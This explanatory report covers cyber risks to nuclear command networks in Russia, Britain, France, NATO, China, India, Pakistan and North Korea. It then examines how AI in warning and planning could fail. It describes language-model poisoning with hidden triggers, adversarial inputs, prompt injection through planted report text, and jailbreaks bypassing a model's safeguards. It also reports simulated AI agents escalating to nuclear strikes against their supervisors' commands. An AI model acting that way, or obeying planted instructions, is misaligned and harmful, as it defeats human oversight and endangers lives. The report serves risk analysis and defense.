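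Russia's satellites have also had a common-cause failure. In May 2001, a fire at a military space control center may have cut contact with all four of Russia's working early-warning satellites. The fire showed that all four could depend on one building, though Podvig (2001), in *The fire may be serious, but there is no reason for concern*, saw no danger to any country.

The satellites are in poor condition again. The *Early warning* archive on Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, reported in March 2025 that only three seemed to be working, and in December that the system was "not in good shape". When satellite coverage has gaps, Russian officers must rely more on radar alone, and an intruder trying to fake an attack would have fewer sensors to fool.

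### Unpaid bills and stolen cable

On 21 September 1994, Moscow's electricity company cut off power to the headquarters of Russia's strategic missile forces because the military owed it 50 billion roubles, about £13 million. The force's commander, Igor Sergeyev, said the cut could have "considerably complicated" control of the arsenal if officers hadn't switched on backup power (Womack 1994, *Electrical supply cut off to Russian missiles*). The cut lasted four hours (Reeves 1999, *Russian air defence has power cut off*).

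This power cut affected the central command post itself and seriously tested the backup supply, which worked. In July 1999, another unpaid bill left air defense radars in the Khabarovsk region without reliable power for nearly three days. The local missile forces lost power too, although Moscow said combat units were unaffected.

There is less evidence on stolen cable. Citing CIA reports, Blair wrote that thieves disrupted operations at some nuclear facilities seven times in the fall of 1996 by digging up communications cables for their metal. He didn't name the facilities or say whether any of the cables carried launch orders.

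Equipment faults came closer to the launch system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the central system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it couldn't send commands, and that a few silos or regiments reported being in "combat mode". Blair, again relying on the CIA, described equipment switching to that mode spontaneously. The Federation's account is less alarming because it adds that the main system could still prevent an accidental launch.

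Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned in early 1997 that Russia might soon be unable to control its missiles. Blair thought Rodionov might have been trying to get money, but noted that he repeated the warning after leaving office. Other officials denied that control was weakening.

American intelligence worried more about Russian insiders than about hackers. *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a CIA report obtained by The Washington Times, judged that people with enough time could defeat all the technical locks, probably within days or weeks. The CIA still considered an unauthorized missile launch unlikely in normal conditions. By 2002, American intelligence considered accidental or unauthorized use "highly unlikely", according to Bleek's *Report Evaluates Russian Nuclear Weapons Security*. These assessments describe a period of economic collapse, so they are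 poor evidence about Russia's network today.

### A hacked missile designer and two million documents

The first of Russia's more recent exposures was a cyber intrusion at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which designs missiles and military spacecraft near Moscow. In May 2022, its staff noticed suspicious traffic from their email server. The intrusion became public in August 2023, after researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a leaked collection of the firm's emails. In *Comrades in Arms*, Hegel and Milenkoski attributed the intrusion to two North Korean groups. One had taken over the email server, and the other had installed a program on the internal network to control infected computers. The attackers' servers had been active since about November 2021, so they may have had access for six months before staff noticed.

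NPO Mashinostroyeniya developed Avangard, a nuclear-armed glide vehicle, so its designs would be valuable to another missile program. But the researchers described office systems and reported no connection to military command. Their evidence of the intrusion is good because it includes staff messages about it.

In May 2025, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that they had obtained more than two million Russian military procurement documents. Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* (2025) summarizes the findings. The documents include hundreds of blueprints of missile bases around Yasny, near the border with Kazakhstan. They show control rooms, tunnels, alarm sensors and, in some cases, surveillance cameras. Construction companies kept uploading secret papers to public databases after Russia restricted access to such records. The journalists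 got around the remaining barriers by using servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called it "absolutely incredible" that reporters could find such material. The documents include information about IT systems and suppliers, which an intruder could use to choose a company to compromise. Plans of the warhead storage bunkers weren't publicly available, and there is no report that the documents contain launch codes or give anyone access to the command network.

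Thieves have physically reached Russian command equipment at least once. In December 2020, police were investigating the theft of radio gear worth a million roubles from an Ilyushin-80 on the ground at Taganrog, according to The Week's *Thieves steal equipment from Russia's 'doomsday' nuclear war plane*. The plane is one of four that would serve as flying command posts in a nuclear war. No public evidence suggests that the thieves wanted more than the resale value.

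### Does Trident run on Windows?

Britain's only nuclear weapons are Trident missiles on four Vanguard-class submarines. By December 2008, the Royal Navy had fitted all its submarines with a command system based on Windows 2000 and Windows XP, nicknamed "Windows for Warships". Abaimov and Ingram (2017), in *Hacking UK Trident*, describe this system as handling tactical information and torpedoes. They say that separate networks control the submarine and its weapons, although popular accounts often conclude that Windows controls the missiles. An intruder in the Windows system could, for example, mislead the crew about nearby ships, but would still have to get into another network to affect the missiles.

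Abaimov and Ingram wrote their study for BASIC, a London think tank that works toward nuclear disarmament. They used only public sources and tested no equipment. They argue that isolation at sea gives limited protection because a submarine spends more than half its time in port, where workers load software and replace parts. Someone could plant a malicious program there and set it to act later, perhaps when a launch order arrives. They also cite William McNeilly, a junior sailor who said in 2015 that he and others often boarded without a bag check. The Navy investigated and rejected most of his claims.

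One of the study's reassurances is too strong. It says that very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines at roughly 300 bits per second, doesn't have the capacity to deliver malware. A 5,000-character program contains 40,000 bits and would take

40,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 133 seconds

or a little over two minutes. The better protection is that the sender would need the encryption keys, and the receiver would have to run the data as a program instead of displaying it as a message.

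The Independent reported the study as a warning of an attack that could start a nuclear war. The study made the more cautious claim that only a state or an exceptionally well-resourced group could do serious damage.

The government answered very little of this. Michael Fallon, then defense secretary, had said that the submarines "operate in isolation" on patrol. When a member of Parliament asked about Trident's cybersecurity a month after the study appeared, Fallon (2017), in *Trident*, replied that the ministry continually assessed the fleet but wouldn't discuss specific systems. A year earlier, Dunne (2016), in *Trident Submarines*, had told Parliament that the Defense Science Board's warning about American forces "has not alerted us to anything new". That could mean Britain had already dealt with the same problems, or only that it knew about them.

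In August 2024, The Telegraph reported that developers in Belarus and Siberia had worked on a staff intranet for Rolls-Royce Submarines, which builds the reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines. According to Kyiv Post, the contractor, WM Reply, used developers without security clearance, and its employees discussed using the names of dead British people to hide the developers' involvement. WM Reply later told Rolls-Royce that it was using offshore workers but didn't say where they were.

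The intranet held employees' personal details and information about the company's organizational structure, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find someone to bribe or deceive. Rolls-Royce said it had checked all the code and found no breach, and the Ministry of Defence said the system's integrity was never compromised. No command system was involved, but the deception is worrying because a contractor willing to hide its programmers' identities could do the same on a more sensitive project.

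### NATO and France

NATO's nuclear mission relies on American B61 bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Chatham House's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication* calls the alliance's command system "inextricably linked" to the American one. Each member is responsible for securing its own physical connections, so well-protected equipment can still depend on a host country's weaker servers. An intruder in those servers might disrupt consultation or delay an aircraft, but arming a bomb would still require American authorization.

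The institute also reports that experts disagree about how feasible a cyberattack on nuclear command would be. Attackers would have to find a way in, map a secret network and disable its backups. They would also need to test their program beforehand, and might have to rewrite it whenever the owner changed the configuration.

In France, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Chatham House's *NATO Allies' Nuclear Planning and NC3 Architecture* describes two routes for the order. The order normally travels over RAMSES, a hardened network with many interconnections. If that fails, the military can use SYDEREC, a last-resort system whose antennas hang from balloons carried by truck.

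In the best-known French incident, the Conficker worm infected ordinary computers on the navy's internal network in January 2009. The network hadn't received Microsoft's security updates, and the worm disrupted logistics and communications. The Defense Ministry denied reports that aircraft couldn't download their flight plans, and there is no public evidence that the worm reached the nuclear network.

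### China, India and Pakistan

Political scientist Fiona Cunningham examined China's command system in a 2019 paper for the Nautilus Institute, using Chinese military texts and other open sources. She found that the system strongly emphasized central control by the top leadership and that most warheads were kept apart from their missiles in peacetime. In 2010, Mark Stokes of the Project 2049 Institute had described a storage system in which a central depot in the Qinling mountains supplied small numbers of warheads to missile bases.

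In December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. It has also reported for several years that China is preparing to launch on warning. These are an adversary's estimates, but commercial satellite images independently confirm that the silos exist.

No good public source documents an intrusion into Chinese nuclear command. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies precise time to communications, defense and other networks. Accurate timing matters to any network whose stations take turns transmitting, as the F.E. Warren blackout showed. But the accusation came from a rival government, and the ministry didn't mention nuclear forces.

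India's best-documented case is from 2012, when The Indian Express reported that hackers had infected computers without internet connections at the Eastern Naval Command in Visakhapatnam. The malware copied files to a hidden folder on USB drives and sent them to addresses in China when someone plugged one of the drives into a connected machine. The navy confirmed that it was investigating. India was testing its first nuclear missile submarine, *Arihant*, at Visakhapatnam, but reporters couldn't establish whether the stolen files concerned it. India's nuclear weapons come under a separate organization, the Strategic Forces Command, and nobody reported a breach there.

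In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The government first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then dismissed three officers for not following procedure. The accident involved neither hacking nor a nuclear weapon, but it shows that a crew's mistake can violate the "never" requirement when a missile is ready to fire.

Much less is known about Pakistan. Its officials say that a National Command Authority controls the weapons and that code locks protect them, and outside analysts generally think it stores warheads separately from their delivery systems. Outsiders can't check the locks, and there is no well-sourced public account of an intrusion into its nuclear command.

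### Did the United States sabotage North Korea's missiles?

David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program in 2014. Many test missiles then failed. The Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in seven of its eight launches in 2016. The reporters relied on interviews with officials and on public records, and said they couldn't measure how much the American program had contributed to the failures.

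New missiles often fail without any sabotage. If the chance of failure on each launch is *p*, the probability of at least seven failures in eight is

P = 8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸

If each Musudan launch had a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches would be about 4 percent, which would make the record look suspicious. If each had a 75 percent chance of failing, it would be about 37 percent. The record therefore can't settle whether sabotage caused the failures unless one knows how unreliable the Musudan would have been anyway. Jeffrey Lewis, a North Korea weapons specialist, argued that most of the country's other missiles were flying successfully in those years and that failures were normal for a new design. In 2017 North Korea switched to a different engine and flew several longer-range missiles successfully.

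An American program to disrupt the tests probably existed, but the claim that it caused the failures is unproven. Even if it did, tampering with a part to spoil a test is different from breaking into the network that would carry a launch order. In September 2025, the Times reported an operation closer to such a break-in. Its anonymous sources said that Navy SEALs landed in North Korea in 2019 to plant a device that would intercept Kim Jong Un's communications, and abandoned the mission after killing several civilians.

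### How design changes the risk

A state that stores warheads apart from missiles has to send several orders before it can fire: release the warheads, move them, attach them and launch. Suppose an intruder trying to forge all four orders had a one-in-ten chance of success each time. All four forgeries would work only once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴), and people would have hours to notice the convoys. But if each genuine order had a 95 percent chance of arriving under attack, all four would arrive only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Separate storage therefore makes an unauthorized launch less likely but an authorized one less reliable. During a crisis, it also puts warheads on the road, where thieves might reach them more easily.

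British submarines can act without a fresh order. Each carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if an attack has destroyed the government. Abaimov and Ingram say the codes needed to authenticate each stage of a launch are in safes on board. Cutting communications therefore wouldn't disarm the submarine, but it could lead the commander to conclude wrongly that Britain no longer had a government. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

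An intruder could create that impression only by silencing the Navy's main transmitter, the NATO transmitters that can replace it, and civilian radio, probably for a long time. Chatham House notes that the submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire, which gives the Navy time to restore contact. That delay also makes a faked attack much less useful against Britain than against a country that might launch on warning.

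Russia's General Staff can reportedly launch land-based missiles from its war rooms, bypassing the crews in the field. This allows a launch even if crews refuse or can't be reached. It also removes people who might question a false order, so the security of a few central posts matters more than in the American system, where two crews have to vote to launch.

Russia has also built a system to retaliate if its leaders are dead, called Perimeter and often known as the "dead hand". According to Blair, the General Staff first has to switch it on. If its sensors then register nuclear explosions on Russian territory and it loses contact with the General Staff, it launches command rockets that transmit firing signals to the missiles. A cyberattack alone might cut that contact. If the system was already on, the explosion sensors would be the only barrier left for an intruder to defeat. Blair's description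 dates from the 1990s, and there is no recent official account of the safeguards.

North Korea's published rule seems to have fewer barriers to a nuclear strike. Under a law adopted in September 2022, a nuclear strike shall follow "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces. The law doesn't require anyone to detect a nuclear explosion first, and it doesn't specify whether a cyberattack counts as a hostile attack. Outsiders don't know whether any equipment can launch the strike without a human decision, or whether "automatically" is an instruction to officers.

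## What weaknesses would AI inside the network add?

There is no public evidence that the United States uses AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or that it plans to. The military wants AI for work that leads up to that decision, such as sorting sensor data and preparing plans, and for protecting the network against intruders. A compromised model in one of those jobs couldn't issue a launch order, but its output could mislead the people with the authority to issue one.

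### What the military uses and plans

Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon in mid-2026, while the department concentrated on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Cybersecurity for NC3 was the only nuclear use they mentioned as still advancing.

Missile warning will probably be the next part of the network to use AI. Present systems detect and track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile. In September 2026, Defense News reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office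 that buys commercial technology, planned to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and look for connections that analysts might miss.

Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, also wants to add "non-traditional sensors" to the attack-warning system. In his 2025 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he argued that real-time data from more sources would make warnings more accurate. The added sources would also give an intruder more inputs to tamper with, and officers would probably need more software to combine the data.

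No public source shows AI choosing the routes for nuclear orders or checking their authentication codes. But the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A model built for conventional war could therefore influence what nuclear commanders see.

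Strategic Command's stated position has changed little. General Cotton, its previous commander, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service. He also expected AI to help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In August 2026, his successor, Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized NC3 (Salem, *STRATCOM*). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* adds that Correll wanted AI for "decision and warfighting advantage" and stressed protecting the integrity of the information behind decisions. These are general statements of intent that don't identify a model or a contract.

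### What the rules forbid

The main law is a passage in the 2025 defense act, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The section is a statement of policy that bans no particular use of AI and sets no test or penalty. It also supports AI that makes strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure.

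Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode believes the provision allows AI in early warning and communications while ensuring that people give the final authorization. "Ensuring" is too strong, because the law uses the word "should".

Section 1638 mentions human action only in execution, but the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Sorting warning data informs a decision, so a literal reading of the review would require a person at that stage too.

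Congress may go further. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would prohibit AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Liang found the House committee's text less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft.

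The administration has been loosening other restraints. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Since section 1638 doesn't make any use unlawful, a company with such a contract presumably couldn't keep its model out of nuclear planning. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, within 90 days according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition. The Senate draft would define the phrase in more detail and have DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's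 funds by two-thirds.

China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such principles need "operational safeguards" to be meaningful. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, so some states might see advantages in automation. Even if every nuclear state honored a ban on AI launch decisions, AI used for warning and planning could still fail in the ways described next.

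### How learned models fail

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, and an engineer can read a short program line by line. A training program builds a learned model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit a set of examples. Reading the weights reveals very little about how the model will behave. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with arms control, where inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. They conclude that AI has no comparable test for harmful behavior.

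**Tampered training data.** An intruder who gets into an archive of infrared recordings could relabel a few hundred launches that share an unusual flicker as forest fires. A model trained on the archive may then miss any launch with that flicker, yet pass every test on ordinary launches. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra clean data didn't weaken the attack.

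The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test sensor classifiers. A military archive is also much harder to reach than the public web. But the result suggests that an intruder who reached the archive might need to change very few records.

**An attacker can mislead a model without altering it** by finding an input that it misreads, such as a heat pattern that an analyst would dismiss but the model labels as a rocket plume. Fixed software can be fooled too, as the Soviet satellites were by sunlight in 1983. But an attacker with a copy of a learned model can use a computer to search for small changes to the input that flip the model's answer.

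Such attacks often work less well outside the laboratory. In 2025, a team led from the University of California, Irvine, tried published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. Keeping a missile-warning model secret would also prevent attackers from practicing openly against it. Stealing the model would remove much of that protection, so its weights would need to be guarded like other nuclear secrets.

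A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. If staff used a model to summarize foreign reports during a crisis, an adversary could plant a sentence in a report instructing the model to describe a routine exercise as preparation for an attack. Authenticating the report wouldn't prevent this, because it could be a genuine copy of a document the adversary wrote.

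In June 2025, security researchers disclosed that a single email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against hidden instructions and similar tricks. Their attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The program that checks the codes in an emergency action message doesn't have this weakness because it compares characters and can't follow written instructions, which is a good reason to keep language models out of it.

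**Tampered model files.** AI models are distributed as files, and some common formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious files of this kind on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Each would have connected the user's computer to an outside machine, and the site's scanner had not flagged them. An intruder could also alter a model's weights, which would leave no suspicious code to find. A digital signature doesn't help if intruders have already compromised the supplier, as happened with SolarWinds.

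**Confident errors on unfamiliar events.** Many classifiers give each possible label a score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a model has only two labels, "missile" and "fire", and an exploding meteor happens to score 6 for the first and 1 for the second. With the usual formula, the model's stated probability of a missile is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 0.993

The 99.3 percent means only that the meteor resembled the training examples of missiles more than those of fires. Designers can add an "unknown" label, but a model can misapply that label too. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so a model meant to recognize one has to learn from tests and simulations. It would be least reliable in a real attack, when reliability matters most, and its designers couldn't measure how much less reliable it would be.

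A related problem is that language models advising planners may favor escalation. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, summarized by Fujimoto and Benz, five models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, better reasoning did not remove the danger, and some simulated agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of 21 simulated crises between commercial models. The scenarios were only text, and no one has proposed giving the models a real arsenal, so these experiments are better evidence against trusting a model's advice in a crisis than of what it would do with a weapon.

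### How many alerts would be false?

Even a very accurate model would raise many false alerts, because most of the events that warning satellites detect are not missiles. By Borja's figures, the satellites detect 8,000 infrared events a year, of which about 200 are missile launches.

Suppose that a classifier catches 99 percent of launches and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. These error rates are invented, since the military hasn't published real ones. In a year, the classifier would produce

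200 × 0.99 = 198 true alerts  
7,800 × 0.01 = 78 false alerts

The share of alerts that are false is then

78 / (198 + 78) ≈ 0.28

About 28 percent of the model's alerts would be false, even though it is "99 percent accurate" by both measures. It would also miss two launches.

Engineers could make the classifier stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of other events, there would be about 8 false alerts a year, or 4 percent of all alerts. But a stricter classifier usually misses more launches, and a missed launch is harder to correct because no alert prompts anyone to look.

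Once a model has recognized a launch, someone or something must still decide whether it is an attack. In an ordinary year, none of the 200 launches is a nuclear attack on the United States. If a second model made that decision and mistook only one harmless launch in a thousand for an attack, it would report a false attack about once every five years (200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year). Existing procedures also have to deal with false alarms, and they do so by having people compare the alert with other sensors and with what is happening in the world.

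### Why a person may not catch the error

A human check works well if the person has time and an independent source of information. Suppose an officer with a separate radar feed recognizes 95 percent of the 78 false alerts, so about four get through. If the officer saw only the model's summary and rejected 20 percent of them, about 62 would get through, even though a "human in the loop" makes the decision in both cases.

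In 1979 and 1980, American officers dismissed false attack warnings because they could check sensor data that the faulty computers had not affected. A model that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment could inadvertently remove that check. The satellites and radars would still work on different physical principles, as dual phenomenology requires, but one error in the model could misrepresent the data from both. To keep the check, officers would need access to the separate feeds and enough practice to read them.

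They might lose that practice if the model were usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking *automation bias*. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton were worried about fading skills and proposed that the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". The Senate committee included the proposal in its draft.

The Patriot air defense system is a real example, although it used fixed software. In March 2003, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot it down, killing both airmen. A person approved the shot, but had about a minute to decide and little information with which to question the classification. The Defense Science Board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

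More recent warnings come from conventional targeting. The US military used AI to identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Missile warning leaves ground crews only a few minutes. If AI shortened the earlier steps, leaders could use the time saved to check the warning, but they could also come to expect a decision sooner.

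People also can't correct an error they never see. If a model discards 7,700 events as harmless, no one will review them all during a crisis. Auditing a random sample afterward would show how often the model discards real launches, but too late to respond to one it missed.

### What AI could improve

Agahi describes several possible benefits of AI. It could sort sensor data faster than analysts can, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and detect unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. The last benefit is especially relevant because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

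There is little public evidence for these benefits. Agahi says Northrop Grumman's software could help "if successful", but no one has published figures for how many false tracks it removed. The Pentagon hasn't released results from using AI to protect NC3 either. Correll wrote in 2025 that the network's cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" over two years, but credited funding from Congress and didn't mention AI.

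Simpler tools can also deal with some of the known faults, as NORAD's check values and the Minuteman network's jam detection do. Engineers can write rules like these in a few lines and test them thoroughly. A learned model is more useful when nobody can write the rule in advance, as with an intruder who uses a real employee's password but behaves slightly differently from that employee. (AI can also search software for flaws before an intruder finds them, which doesn't require putting a model inside the network.)

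Intrusion detection also has a base-rate problem. If a network logged a million events a day and ten were malicious, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Operators might soon ignore it, as operators did with the always-red alarm in GAO's study. The detector could still help if it ranked the real attacks near the top of the alarm list.

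The damage from a bad model depends greatly on what it can control. A monitor that receives copies of network traffic over a one-way link can waste analysts' time or miss an intruder, but it can't change a message. A monitor that can block suspicious traffic could stop a genuine launch order, because such an order is itself rare and unusual. If the same model screened every route an order takes, one error could block every copy.

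## How does AI that finds software flaws change the risk?

An AI model can affect the security of a nuclear command network even from outside it, by searching the network's software for flaws on behalf of an intruder or the owner. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

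### What the December test measured

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulations before.

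Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 100 percent. Those conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from doing such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended.

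The missing defenders may matter less than one would hope, since operators in GAO's 2018 study of weapons did not notice a test team for weeks. The extra access is harder to discount, because a nuclear network's isolation is supposed to deny intruders that access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the summary of the technical report, also describes the target as an "enterprise network", the kind a large company would run.

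AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organizations that the progress "changes the risk calculus".

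Tests on other kinds of equipment had more mixed results. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite". Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This matters because command posts depend on industrial equipment for power and cooling.

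Such skills spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2026, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

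Safeguards are unlikely to stop people from misusing such a model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI independently used GLM-5.3 to build attacks, and it never refused.

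The Defense Science Board's 2013 scale of attackers put those who could only exploit known flaws in the lowest tiers. AI now lets some of them discover new flaws. Attackers in the top tiers still need the resources of a state.

### Less time to patch

PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). However, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the flaws were more than a decade old and that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody fixed those bugs because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team called Calif built working attacks with some help from AI.

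Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were out. Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, while Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Even if it had, anyone who waited for the official patches was exposed to attackers who already knew where the flaws were.

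GAO found that weapon programs also leave known flaws unrepaired, in some cases presumably because they judged a flaw too hard to exploit. If Whittaker's version of the episode is right, such judgments made before 2026 may no longer hold.

A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. They can then exploit it during the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 read fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

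Against the most recent versions, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by the published fix with a second, unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

Keeping code secret gives only limited protection. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

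A simple subtraction shows what this does to an organization that patches slowly:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days to build the attack

If installing a fix takes 60 days and attackers need 30 days to work out an attack, the system is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 58 days. A further cut to 1 day would add only one more day. At that point, the exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly the defender installs the fix. Installing it within a week would reduce the exposure to 5 days.

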